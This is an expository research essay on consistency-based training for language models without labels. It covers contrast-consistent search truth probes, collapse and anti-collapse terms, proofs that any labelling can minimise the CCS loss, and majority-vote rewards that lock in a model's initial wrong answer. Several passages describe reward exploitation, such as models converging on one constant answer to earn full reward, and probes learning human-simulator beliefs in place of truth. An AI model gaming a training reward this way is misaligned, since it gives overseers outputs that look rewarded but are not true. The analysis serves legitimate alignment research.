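# Why consistency training that avoids collapse can still learn something other than the truth

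## Consistency objectives, collapse, and what the remedies remove

Consistency training is a family of methods for getting correct answers out of a language model without supplying correct answers during training. Instead, a method may reward agreement between a model's several answers to one question, between its internal readings of a statement and of the statement's negation, or between the labels it gives to a whole set of examples. A *consistency objective* is a loss or reward that scores outputs by how well they fit each other. These methods rely on the fact that true answers cannot contradict one another, so a set of answers that contains a contradiction also contains an error. But a set of answers can be perfectly consistent and still be entirely false.

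Researchers use such an indirect signal because correct labels run out. For example, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked annotators which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators chose correctly for 60 percent of the test pairs, while a language model given the correct labels reached 80 percent. Training on the annotators' labels would have wasted ability that the model already had. The problem should get worse with time. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that models that become stronger than their supervisors need some other source of reward.

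### Three settings and their trivial solutions

In one setting, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier, on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. They write the same question with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", to make a *contrast pair*, and record the model's activations for each text. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), the source of the cat example, examines the best-known version of this method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains the probe without labels by penalising it when the two probabilities don't add up to one.

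A probe can avoid that penalty entirely by outputting 0.5 for every text. This is an example of *collapse*, in which a solution satisfies a consistency objective without carrying any information. CCS therefore adds a confidence term that penalizes outputs near 0.5.

A probe can be consistent and confident without tracking the truth. It can detect whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No" and give every "Yes" text a probability near one and every "No" text a probability near zero. Each pair of probabilities then sums to about one, but the probe answers yes to every question. The remedy is to normalise the "Yes" and "No" texts separately, subtracting each group's mean activation and dividing by its standard deviation. The average "Yes" text and the average "No" text then coincide. This leaves the probe much less information about the ending, though Farquhar and colleagues describe the removal as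 partial.

A different setting trains the model's answers directly, with a majority-vote reward. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" eight times and produces 408 five times, 398 twice and 418 once. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) describes a procedure that treats 408 as the label, gives a reward of 1 to each of the five answers that match it and 0 to the rest, and updates the model by reinforcement learning. Because the reward doesn't compare answers across questions, a model that answered 0 to every problem would receive the full reward. Training can drift in that direction. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that the average number of distinct answers fell towards one under majority voting, and interprets this as convergence on a single final answer across inputs.

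Papers on voting also use "collapse" for a milder event, in which a model settles on one answer per question. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) study this case, where training concentrates the model on its initial majority answer. They prove that an exploration term that treats all answers alike leaves their ranking unchanged. Such a term may stop the right answer from disappearing, but a wrong answer that starts in the lead stays there. The model's answers are still informative, since they differ from question to question. But they reflect its initial preferences, and the preferred answer wins whether it is right or wrong, as *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also argues.

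Against the constant answer, the natural remedy is a demand for diversity across questions. Its standard form comes from image classification, and *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) sets it out. If $s_i$ is the list of class probabilities that a classifier gives to image $i$ in a batch of $B$ images, and $H$ is entropy (the spread of a distribution), the loss is

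$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i H(s_i) \;-\; H\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_i s_i\right).$$

Minimising the left-hand part makes each prediction sharp, and the right-hand part rewards a batch whose predictions, taken together, spread evenly over the classes. A classifier that puts every image in the same class gets nothing from the right-hand part. But the loss assumes that the classes are about equally common. The same paper warns that when a classifier judges each class separately, the diversity term pushes the mean prediction for every class towards one half, which is badly wrong for a class present in a few percent of images. The same problem would presumably arise with a collection of claims of which few are true. The formula also does not carry over to majority voting as it stands, because free-form answers to mathematics problems do not fall into a fixed list of classes.

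Agreement can also supply the labels for a reward model, whose scores are used to train another model by reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues start from unlabelled comparisons. In one, a user asks for a medium-level sudoku. Response A is a message saying that a puzzle is attached, and response B is an explanation that a sudoku has 81 squares. The model must label the claim that A is more helpful and harmless than B as true or false. The algorithm searches for a set of labels with high *mutual predictability*, meaning that the model can infer each label well from all the others. Marking every claim "true" would make each label trivial to infer, so the algorithm adds the constraint that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. Marking every claim "true" then breaks the rule wherever both orders appear.

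The constraint guarantees very little beyond that. The annotators who judged the blog posts satisfied it perfectly, but they were right only 53.8 percent of the time on the 48 pairs they labelled for training, barely above chance.

### Variance and decorrelation in image learning

Confidence terms, normalisation, diversity terms and logical constraints are all *anti-collapse terms*, additions that make trivial solutions score badly. Researchers in self-supervised image learning met the same problem before anyone trained truth probes. Their networks learn to map two distorted versions, or views, of one photograph to similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. *What Do We Maximize in Self-Supervised Learning?* (2022) notes that agreement between the views leads on its own to constant representations. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing et al.,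 2021) distinguishes complete collapse, in which all embeddings fall on one point, from the less obvious dimensional collapse, in which they occupy only a low-dimensional part of the available space. It reports dimensional collapse in a network with 128 numbers per embedding. The network had learned by pushing the embeddings of different images apart, which prevents complete collapse, but its embeddings still did not vary at all along some directions.

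Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, wrote a separate term against each failure. For a batch of $n$ images whose two views have embeddings $z_i$ and $z'_i$ with $d$ coordinates, the parts of their loss are

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert z_i-z'_i\rVert^2,\qquad v=\frac{1}{d}\sum_j \max\!\left(0,\;1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\right),\qquad c=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j\neq k} C_{jk}^2 .$$

The invariance term $s$ pulls the embeddings of an image's two views together. The variance term $v$ penalizes any coordinate $z^j$ whose standard deviation across the batch falls below 1, and so penalizes constant outputs (the small number $\epsilon$ keeps the calculation stable). The covariance term $c$ sums the squared covariances $C_{jk}$ between different coordinates, which keeps them from all carrying the same signal. The full loss applies $v$ and $c$ to both sets of embeddings and weights $s$,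 $v$ and $c$ by 25, 25 and 1 in the sum.

Bardes and colleagues tested the contributions of $v$ and $c$ by training networks with and without them. They trained for 100 passes over ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and then fitted a linear classifier to the representation. With neither $v$ nor $c$, the network collapsed. With $v$ alone, the classifier reached 57.5 percent accuracy, and with both it reached 68.6 percent. After 1,000 passes with both, it reached 73.2 percent, close to the 76.5 percent of a network of the same design trained with labels.

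The remedy worked, and the solution that survived was also useful. The variance and covariance terms require the embedding to carry information, and the invariance term requires that information to survive a change of view. None of the three specifies that the information should be about objects. But the views were random crops with distorted colours, and two crops of the same photograph mostly share the thing photographed. People therefore supplied much of the knowledge about what mattered when they chose the distortions.

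Truth probes have no equally good source of views. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a probe with a closely related objective, which favours high variance across statements, invariance across paraphrases of a statement, and negative covariance between a statement and its negation, with an optional term for labels. It used models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. It trained the probe on easy questions with Alice and tested it on hard ones with Bob. Averaged over all layers, the best settings scored 0.648 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, against 0.63 for a simple probe built from averages of labelled examples. The variance term improved scores, but the negation term, which has the clearest logical motivation, lowered them. EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.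 It also trained the probe on activations from a different text position than the one used in fine-tuning, which makes the small differences harder to interpret.

### The fixed-noise experiment

In an early experiment, a representation satisfied every anti-collapse term and was still useless. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), Sobal and colleagues trained networks on short videos of a single dot moving about a square. An encoder turned each frame into an embedding, and a second network predicted the next embedding from the current one and the dot's next displacement. One version used the VICReg loss. The researchers then added background noise, either redrawing it for every frame or drawing one pattern per video and keeping it for all 17 frames.

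The dot's position and the noise pattern are both *latent variables*, unobserved quantities that explain the data. With fixed noise, an encoder can drive the entire loss to zero by ignoring the dot and copying the noise values into the embedding. Prediction is perfect because the noise doesn't change from one frame to the next. If the noise is strong enough, the variance requirement is also met, because each video has its own pattern and so the embeddings differ across the batch. The covariance part is also zero because the noise values are independent of each other.

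The training results largely matched this prediction. A linear probe on the embeddings recovered the dot's position well when the noise changed with every frame but failed when the noise stayed fixed, even though the researchers had trained on a million sequences and tuned the settings separately for each noise level. The frames did contain the information, because a network trained to reconstruct the pixels handled fixed noise up to one and a half times the dot's brightness. Sobal and colleagues stress that this is a toy dataset, and they only conjecture that a driving model trained on dash-cam video might learn cloud patterns instead of traffic.

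The later paper *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (Gulati and Nemenman, 2026) reproduced the failure with a contrastive loss, which trains the network to tell the true next embedding from a set of wrong ones, and found it again in a different architecture on real video of a swinging pendulum. Longer videos did not help, but taking the wrong embeddings from the same video instead of from other videos lowered the probe error to about the level of supervised training. The fixed pattern is then common to the right and wrong candidates, so the network cannot use it to tell them apart. Some error remained when the noise changed at about the timescale of the video, and the paper leaves open whether the repair extends to non-contrastive losses such as VICReg. The repair also depends on the experimenters knowing beforehand that the nuisance stays constant within a video while the dynamics do not.

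### Uninformative, or informative about the wrong thing

An output can fail by being uninformative, as when a probe outputs 0.5 for every question, or by being informative about the wrong thing, as the noise embeddings were. Anti-collapse terms discourage uninformative outputs, but they don't rule out a *rival feature*, which is an informative feature other than truth that satisfies the same constraints as truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, for CCS, any yes-or-no property of the questions qualifies.

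Farquhar and colleagues conclude that when many features satisfy the constraints, the one a method finds depends on *salience*, which is how strongly a feature stands out in the model's activations or predictions. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem comparisons in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. A perfectly consistent labelling existed, but their algorithm did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Likewise, a label-free method would find truth only if truth were more salient than the other features that satisfy the constraints.

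With language models, one such rival is an opinion stated in the prompt. When Farquhar and colleagues inserted "Alice thinks it's positive" or "Alice thinks it's negative" at random into film reviews, label-free probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Another rival is the beliefs of a character the model simulates. A character with settled views affirms statements and denies their negations, so its beliefs pass the same consistency test as the truth. The last is the predicted human answer, which is the model's prediction of what a human would say or believe. A probe or other reporter that outputs this answer is called a *human simulator*. EleutherAI observes that language models often reproduce human misconceptions even where their abilities suggest they could do better. The predicted human answer matches the truth wherever people are right, so a test on questions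 people can answer correctly will not distinguish the two.

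## Proofs for probes: which labellings a consistency loss accepts

The CCS loss is simple enough that algebra can show exactly which sets of answers minimise it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that few other features of a language model are likely to share truth's logical structure, so a probe that respects this structure would probably be a truth probe. The algebra shows how much of this reasoning the loss supports and how much depends on what a model's activations contain.

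### The loss, term by term

For each question, the probe reads the activations for the text that ends in "Yes" and for the text that ends in "No". It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Call the outputs for the two texts $p^+$ and $p^-$. The loss for one question is

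$$L_{\text{CCS}}=\big[\,p^+-(1-p^-)\,\big]^2+\min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2 ,$$

and training minimises its average over all the contrast pairs. The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two outputs add up to one. The confidence term, on the right, is zero when at least one output is zero. A few cases show how they interact.

| Outputs $(p^+, p^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
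| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A probe can minimise the consistency term alone by outputting 0.5 everywhere, and the confidence term alone by outputting 0 everywhere. Minimising both terms together pushes each pair of outputs towards (1, 0) or (0, 1).

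The loss rewards extreme outputs so strongly that they stop being useful as probabilities. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is. This move cuts the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001. At best, then, CCS recovers which of two statements a model treats as true, but not how sure the model is.

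To get an answer from a trained probe, Burns and colleagues averaged $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ and predicted "yes" if the result exceeded 0.5. But a probe that gets every answer right has the same loss as one that gets every answer wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore measured each probe's accuracy with its answers as given and with them flipped, and kept the higher figure, so no probe could score below 50 percent.

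### What normalisation can exclude

A probe that detects the word "Yes" outputs (1, 0) on every question, so its loss is zero. Normalisation is the only safeguard against such a probe.

For a linear probe, normalisation rules out this solution completely. Subtracting each group's mean makes the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations each average zero. The probe's score before the sigmoid is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant $b$, so the average score is $b$ in both groups. A detector of "Yes" would need a positive score for every "Yes" text and a negative score for every "No" text, so $b$ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

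The argument fails for nonlinear probes, because two groups of activations with the same mean can still be distributed differently. Levinstein and Herrmann found this with LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta. Their contrast pairs were plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained a small neural network as the probe on normalised activations. On the model's last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for negated ones. Only about half the sentences in each group were true, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. Its loss was only 0.009, but its accuracy was 55 percent.

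Linear probes did no better. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the same paper, gives their accuracy as 53 to 56 percent, with losses between 0.002 and 0.004. If the activations were normalised, these probes cannot have reached such low losses by detecting negation alone. They presumably detected some other property that had little to do with truth.

Even perfect normalisation removes only one of the features a probe could learn instead of truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the difference in wording between the two texts in a contrast pair as the pair's most salient feature, and notes that the next most salient feature need not be knowledge.

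### Every labelling has a probe with zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, for any rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, some probe has zero CCS loss and answers every question according to $h$. The rule could give the correct answers, the results of coin tosses, or a 1 whenever the question has an even number of letters.

The proof constructs the probe directly:

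1. For each question $q$, set $p^+=h(q)$ and $p^-=1-h(q)$.
2. Where $h(q)=1$, the outputs are (1, 0). Where $h(q)=0$, they are (0, 1). Both cost nothing, so the average loss is zero. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so no probe can do better.
3. The averaged prediction is $\tfrac12\big[h(q)+1-(1-h(q))\big]=h(q)$, so the probe's answer is the one that $h$ assigns.

The converse also holds. If the confidence term is zero, the smaller output is 0, and if the consistency term is also zero, the other output must be 1. Every zero-loss probe therefore corresponds to one labelling of the questions, and every labelling has such a probe. Burns and colleagues usually trained on 600 questions from a dataset, which can be labelled in $2^{600}$ (about $4\times10^{180}$) ways, all with the same loss. A real probe's loss never reaches zero, because a sigmoid's output stays strictly between 0 and 1, but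 it can get arbitrarily close.

### Imperfect probes have rivals too

Theorem 2 states that for any probe, whatever its loss, and any labelling $g$, there is another probe with exactly the same loss that answers according to $g$. This addresses the objection that real probes never have zero loss, and that the truth could still have a lower loss than its rivals among imperfect probes.

Farquhar and colleagues prove it for a slightly different loss. The original confidence term looks only for outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1, which biases the probe downwards. For example, among probes that output the same number everywhere, the one with the lowest loss outputs 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this bias, so they replace the confidence term with

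$$\min\{p^+,\;p^-,\;1-p^+,\;1-p^-\}^2 ,$$

which treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike.

The proof then changes the original probe one question at a time. Where the probe already gives the answer that $g$ assigns, leave both outputs alone. Where it gives the opposite answer, replace $p^+$ with $1-p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1-p^-$. This replacement has three effects:

1. The quantity inside the consistency term, $p^++p^--1$, changes sign. Its square stays the same.
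2. The four numbers inside the new confidence term change places, so their minimum stays the same.
3. The averaged prediction $\tilde p$ becomes $1-\tilde p$, so the answer switches.

Suppose a probe outputs (0.8, 0.3) for some question. Its averaged prediction is 0.75, so the answer is yes, and its symmetrised loss is $0.01+0.04=0.05$. After the replacement, the outputs are (0.2, 0.7) and the averaged prediction is 0.25, so the answer is no, but the loss is still 0.05.

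The published proof misses the case where the averaged prediction is exactly 0.5. The replacement then leaves it at 0.5, so the answer does not switch. The theorem therefore needs the condition that the original probe has no such ties, though this matters little in practice.

The change to the loss is also unnecessary. The proof can swap the two outputs instead of subtracting each from one, so that (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.3, 0.8). Swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ changes neither term of the original loss, so the loss stays at 0.10, while the averaged prediction falls from 0.75 to 0.25. This version of the proof makes the underlying reason easier to see. The answer to the question depends on which text is true, but the loss is the same whichever output belongs to each text.

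### Would richer logic single out the truth?

Burns and colleagues suggest adding consistency constraints beyond negation. They describe how conjunction, the logical "and", could identify which of a probe's two clusters holds the true statements. If two statements fall in different clusters, one is true and the other false, so their conjunction must be false. The cluster that contains the conjunction is therefore the cluster of false statements.

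We can test how far this idea goes with three statements whose truth values do not depend on one another: "The kettle is hot", "The window is open" and "The cat is indoors". Each can be true or false, so the world can be in $2^3=8$ states. We count two sentences as the same proposition if they are true in exactly the same states. Each proposition then corresponds to the set of states in which it is true, so there are $2^8=256$ propositions. These include "The kettle is hot", compounds such as "The window is open or the cat is indoors", and one proposition that is true in every state. Pairing each proposition with its negation gives 128 pairs.

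If the only rule is that a proposition and its negation must have opposite labels, each of the 128 pairs can be labelled in two ways, independently of the others. So $2^{128}$ labellings, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$, satisfy the rule.

If we add the rule that "X and Y" is true exactly when X and Y are both true, only eight labellings remain. All 256 propositions can be written using the three original statements, "not" and "and". For instance, "X or Y" means the same as "not (not X and not Y)". So once the three original statements have labels, the two rules fix every other label. There are eight ways to label three statements, and each leads to a labelling without contradictions, because the labelling lists what would be true in one state of the world.

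Consistency rules out the vast majority of labellings, including almost all those that follow coin tosses or the number of letters in a sentence. It also rules out the exact reverse of the truth. If the kettle is hot and the cat is outdoors, the reversed labelling marks "The kettle is hot and the cat is indoors" as true but "The kettle is hot" as false.

But seven of the eight remaining labellings are wrong, and logic alone can't pick out the correct one. Each labelling contains all the beliefs of someone who has an opinion about the kettle, the window and the cat and reasons perfectly from it. If, of these three, she is wrong only about the window, she will also be wrong about every compound statement whose truth depends on the window, but her beliefs will not contradict each other.

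Other familiar constraints do not help:

- **Balance.** A requirement that half the propositions be true excludes none of the eight. Each labelling marks one proposition in every negation pair as true, and so marks 128 of the 256.
- **Paraphrase.** A rule that sentences with the same meaning must have the same label also excludes nothing, because the example already counts such sentences as one proposition. When EleutherAI added a paraphrase term to its probe, it judged that the term might be slightly useful.
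- **Probability.** If the labels can be degrees of belief instead of true or false, the laws of probability permit any way of dividing belief among the eight states. Demanding full confidence brings back the same eight labellings.

More statements make the remaining number larger. With 100 independent statements, $2^{100}$ labellings satisfy all of logic.

The independence of the statements matters here. Burns and colleagues give "Is 22+59=237?" as an example of a question with a clear answer, and constraints that included the rules of arithmetic would exclude "yes". For such questions, consistency can amount to a proof. But somebody has to supply the rules of arithmetic and treat them as true, and no comparable rules determine whether a window is open.

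Philosophers have long raised a similar objection to coherence theories of truth, which hold that a statement is true if it belongs to a coherent system of statements. The objection is that many incompatible systems are coherent, and they can't all be true. CCS uses coherence to find the truth rather than to define it, but it has the same problem, because choosing between coherent systems requires something other than coherence.

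### Levinstein and Herrmann's argument

Levinstein and Herrmann reach a similar conclusion without relying on the details of the CCS loss. They argue that coherence concerns only how probabilities relate to each other, and that many things besides truth can have probabilities that relate in the right way. Let $x$ be a statement and $P$ any property of statements, such as being commonly believed. Every probability function satisfies

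$$\Pr\big(x\wedge P(x)\big)+\Pr\big(\neg x\vee\neg P(x)\big)=1 ,$$

because the proposition on the right is the negation of the one on the left. So the probabilities of "$x$ is true and commonly believed" are just as coherent as the probabilities of "$x$ is true". Levinstein and Herrmann add that checking all the axioms of probability would rule out some properties but would not come close to isolating truth.

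The equation does not quite establish that such a property would pass the CCS test. It pairs a compound proposition with the negation of that compound, whereas CCS applies the same probe to $x$ and to not-$x$. Consider a probe that outputs 1 for texts that are true and commonly believed and 0 for all others. If the true half of a pair is an obscure fact, the probe outputs 0 for both halves, and the loss is 1. The property therefore passes only if the true half of every pair is commonly believed. Many test sets nearly meet this condition because researchers prefer questions with well-established answers, but the probe would have a high loss on a set of obscure facts.

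Their other example, "most people believe $x$", is a more serious rival. On any question where most people believe one of the two answers, the probe outputs 1 for that answer and 0 for its opposite, so the loss is zero even if most people are wrong.

Richer logical rules can sometimes rule out this rival too. Suppose Ann believes that the kettle is hot and the window is open, Ben believes that the kettle is hot and the window is closed, and Cara believes that the kettle is cold and the window is open. Two of the three believe the kettle is hot, and two believe the window is open, but only Ann believes both. A probe for majority belief would label each statement true and their conjunction false. It would satisfy the negation rule but break the conjunction rule, even though each person's beliefs are consistent. Real people also contradict themselves, so a thorough enough logical test might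 detect a probe that reproduced their opinions exactly, though it would not detect one that followed a single person whose beliefs were consistent but mistaken.

Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to face this problem. They think additional constraints could exclude trivial features, but speculate that powerful models will be able to simulate other agents, whose beliefs would also satisfy those constraints. Burns had suggested in 2022 that few such rivals to the truth would exist, which is a claim about models rather than logic.

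Labelled examples don't automatically solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on correctly labelled statements, almost none of which contained a negation. Using the last layer, these probes scored 82.6 percent on scientific facts, a subject not in their training data, but only 40.8 percent on negations of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised the score on negations only to 52.6 percent. The probes had apparently learned something that matched truth on the training statements but not elsewhere. With labels, though, a researcher can add examples on which the two differ. Adding unlabelled questions doesn't help CCS in this way, because the theorems hold for any number of questions.

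### From existence to training

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a rival probe exists as a mathematical function. They are clear that this does not show that a linear probe can compute that function from a model's activations, or that training would find it.

On a small dataset, linear probes can express nearly all the rival labellings. Suppose there are $n$ contrast pairs, the activations have at least $2n-2$ coordinates, and the only linear relations among the normalised activations are that each group averages zero. Then for any labelling with at least one "yes" and at least one "no", some choice of weights gives every text a score with the required sign. Scaling up those weights brings the loss as close to zero as one likes. Normalisation excludes only the two labellings that answer every question "yes" or every question "no".

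Such a probe may only have memorised the training pairs, in which case its answers to new questions would be worthless. For a rival to carry over to new questions, the activations must represent it in the same way from one question to the next, which favours some rivals over others. For instance, whether a question mentions an animal is the same for both texts in a pair, so the probe would have to reverse its reading on the "No" text. Experiments would have to show whether the activations make that easy. A probe that tracks a person's beliefs needs no such reversal, because somebody who would agree with one text would disagree with the other, just as one text is true and the other false.

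It remains uncertain which solution training will find. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the outcome to inductive biases, a training procedure's tendencies to reach some solutions more readily than others, which can depend on the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the model. These biases might well favour the truth, and Burns and colleagues have evidence that they often do on ordinary datasets. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards particular answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. CCS often worked with only a few contrast pairs, when a linear probe can fit the most labellings relative to the information available. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent on other datasets, which a memorised or accidental labelling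 could not achieve.

The consistency loss may deserve little of the credit for these results. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations and finds the direction along which the differences vary most. It averaged 70.1 percent. EleutherAI explains why it works with a standard identity. If $a$ and $b$ are the scores of the two texts along some direction, then

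$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b)=\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b).$$

A direction does well if its scores vary a lot and the scores of the two texts in a pair tend to move in opposite directions, a loose form of negation consistency. Unlike the CCS loss, which ranks all labellings equally, this objective gives the best score to whichever feature produces the largest differences, whether or not that feature is truth. Its accuracy is similar to that of CCS, which suggests that CCS also succeeds mainly when truth is salient, as Farquhar and colleagues argue.

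The accuracy figures also don't show that the salient feature was truth. The datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles and the contents of short passages, which people mostly judge correctly, so a human simulator would have scored about as well. An experimenter needs questions for which truth and a known rival imply different answers. The simplest way to get them is to put the rival into the text, as Farquhar and colleagues did with random words and Alice's opinions.

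## Proofs for rewards: what voting and agreement accept

A majority-vote reward has as many perfect solutions as the CCS loss. For a question $x$, the model samples $n$ answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$. Let $C(a)$ be the number of samples that give the answer $a$. The reward for sample $i$ is

$$r_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i=\hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{where}\qquad \hat a=\arg\max_a C(a).$$

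He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list six published methods that use this rule.

Suppose a model always answers question $x$ with $h(x)$, where $h$ is any rule that assigns one answer to each question. All $n$ samples then equal $h(x)$, so $h(x)$ wins the vote and every sample receives the maximum reward of 1. Conversely, suppose the model draws at least two samples per question and gives two different answers to some question, each with nonzero probability. Its samples will sometimes disagree, and those outside the majority will receive 0. With at least two samples per question, the policies with the maximum expected reward are therefore exactly those with one fixed answer per question.

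A test with ten questions and four options has $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ such policies, of which one is entirely correct. A rule against giving the same answer everywhere removes four of them. Requiring the model to use each option at least twice still leaves 226,800, and would exclude the correct policy if the answer key used some option only once. As with probes, requiring agreement across paraphrases excludes none of the original policies. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *JURY-RL* that rewarding such agreement often makes training more stable but usually only delays the point at which a model exploits the reward.

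Once a model consistently gives the same answer, the reward provides no signal to change it. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each sample by its *advantage*, the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation plus a small constant. If all the samples agree, every reward equals the average of 1, so every advantage is zero, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

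### Which answer wins the vote

All these policies earn the same reward, so the model's starting point determines which one it learns. Let $y^*$ be the answer to which the model initially gives the highest probability. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* states that under gradient ascent on the majority-vote reward, the probability of $y^*$ converges to 1. When $y^*$ is wrong, the model ends up earning full reward for it.

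The proof follows the logarithm of the probability of $y^*$. Only samples that give $y^*$ earn a reward, so each update raises this logarithm by an amount proportional to

$$\pi(y^*)\,\lVert\nabla\ln\pi(y^*)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\pi(y^*)$ is the current probability. The logarithm can never exceed 0, so it must converge. The published proof concludes that it converges to 0, which does not follow, since a rising sequence can level off below its ceiling. But the gap is easy to close in the proof's own setting, where each answer has a separate adjustable score. There, the increments shrink to zero only as $\pi(y^*)$ approaches 1.

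The more serious gap is that the proof treats the winner of the sampled vote as the most probable answer, but the two can differ when the number of samples is finite. *PowerFlow* (2026) avoids the problem by proving convergence for updates that use the exact expected reward, and explicitly leaves out the sampled case. He et al. prove that the model approaches its initial majority answer at a geometric rate, but they assume that the majority answer stays the same during training.

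Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question with probability 45 percent, the right answer with probability 40 percent, and another wrong answer with probability 15 percent. Suppose also that the model draws enough samples that the most probable answer always wins, and that each update doubles the winner's odds against each of the other answers.

| Updates | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
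|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 62.1% | 27.6% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 17.0% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 2.7% | 1.0% |

After five updates, the model almost never gives the right answer, which began only five percentage points behind the most common one. If the 45 percent answer had been right, the votes, rewards and updates would have been the same, and accuracy on this question would have risen from 45 to 96 percent.

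Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model, and this penalty also favours the wrong answer. It is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Moving all the probability to an answer that began with probability $p$ incurs a penalty of at least $\lambda\ln(1/p)$, which is $0.80\lambda$ for the wrong answer and $0.92\lambda$ for the right one.

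### How sampling changes the result

With eight samples, the outcome is much less certain. If ties are broken at random, the right answer wins the first vote about 42 percent of the time, the leading wrong answer 54 percent and the other wrong answer 5 percent. Even with 64 samples, the right answer would beat the leading wrong one in about a third of first votes. An early win makes further wins more likely, so a few lucky votes can reverse the initial ranking of the answers.

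Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. They study questions whose answers are single tokens, the units of text that a model produces. Let $\zeta_0$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the two leading answers' initial probabilities, which is $\ln(0.45/0.40)\approx0.118$ in the example. If each answer has its own adjustable score and the step size $\eta$ is small, then

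$$\Pr(\text{runner-up wins})\approx\Pr\!\left(Y>\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where $Y$ is a standard normal variable and $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise that the votes accumulate. In their own illustration, with ten options, eight samples per vote and a step size of 0.02, the runner-up won 30 percent of the runs. By this formula, a quarter of the step size would cut that to about 15 percent, because smaller steps average over more votes before the race is decided.

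In a neural network, the answers also share parameters, so an update to one answer changes the scores of others. Votes against the trailing answers can therefore lower the score of one of the two leaders more than the other's. Hwang and colleagues prove that this shifts the boundary between the starting points from which each leader wins, so the initial favourite can even be more likely to lose. The 2025 proposition therefore describes an idealised case, and the most probable initial answer is only a good first guess at the winner.

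The formula depends on the gap, the step size and the noise, but not on which answer is correct. The noise therefore helps the right answer when it starts in second place and harms it when it starts in first.

Shared parameters also let learning from one question change the answer to another, an effect that the proofs for a single question leave out. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes a training run in which 13 of 66 initially wrong majorities had become right after 20 steps. So a wrong majority on one question is not enough to predict the outcome of a whole training run.

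Training on majority votes leads to the correct answer to a question only if that answer is the most probable one at the start, and the samples are numerous enough or the training steps small enough to preserve its lead. He et al. reach a similar condition for a wider family of rewards based on a model's confidence or self-agreement. These rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps when its confidence matches correctness and harms it otherwise.

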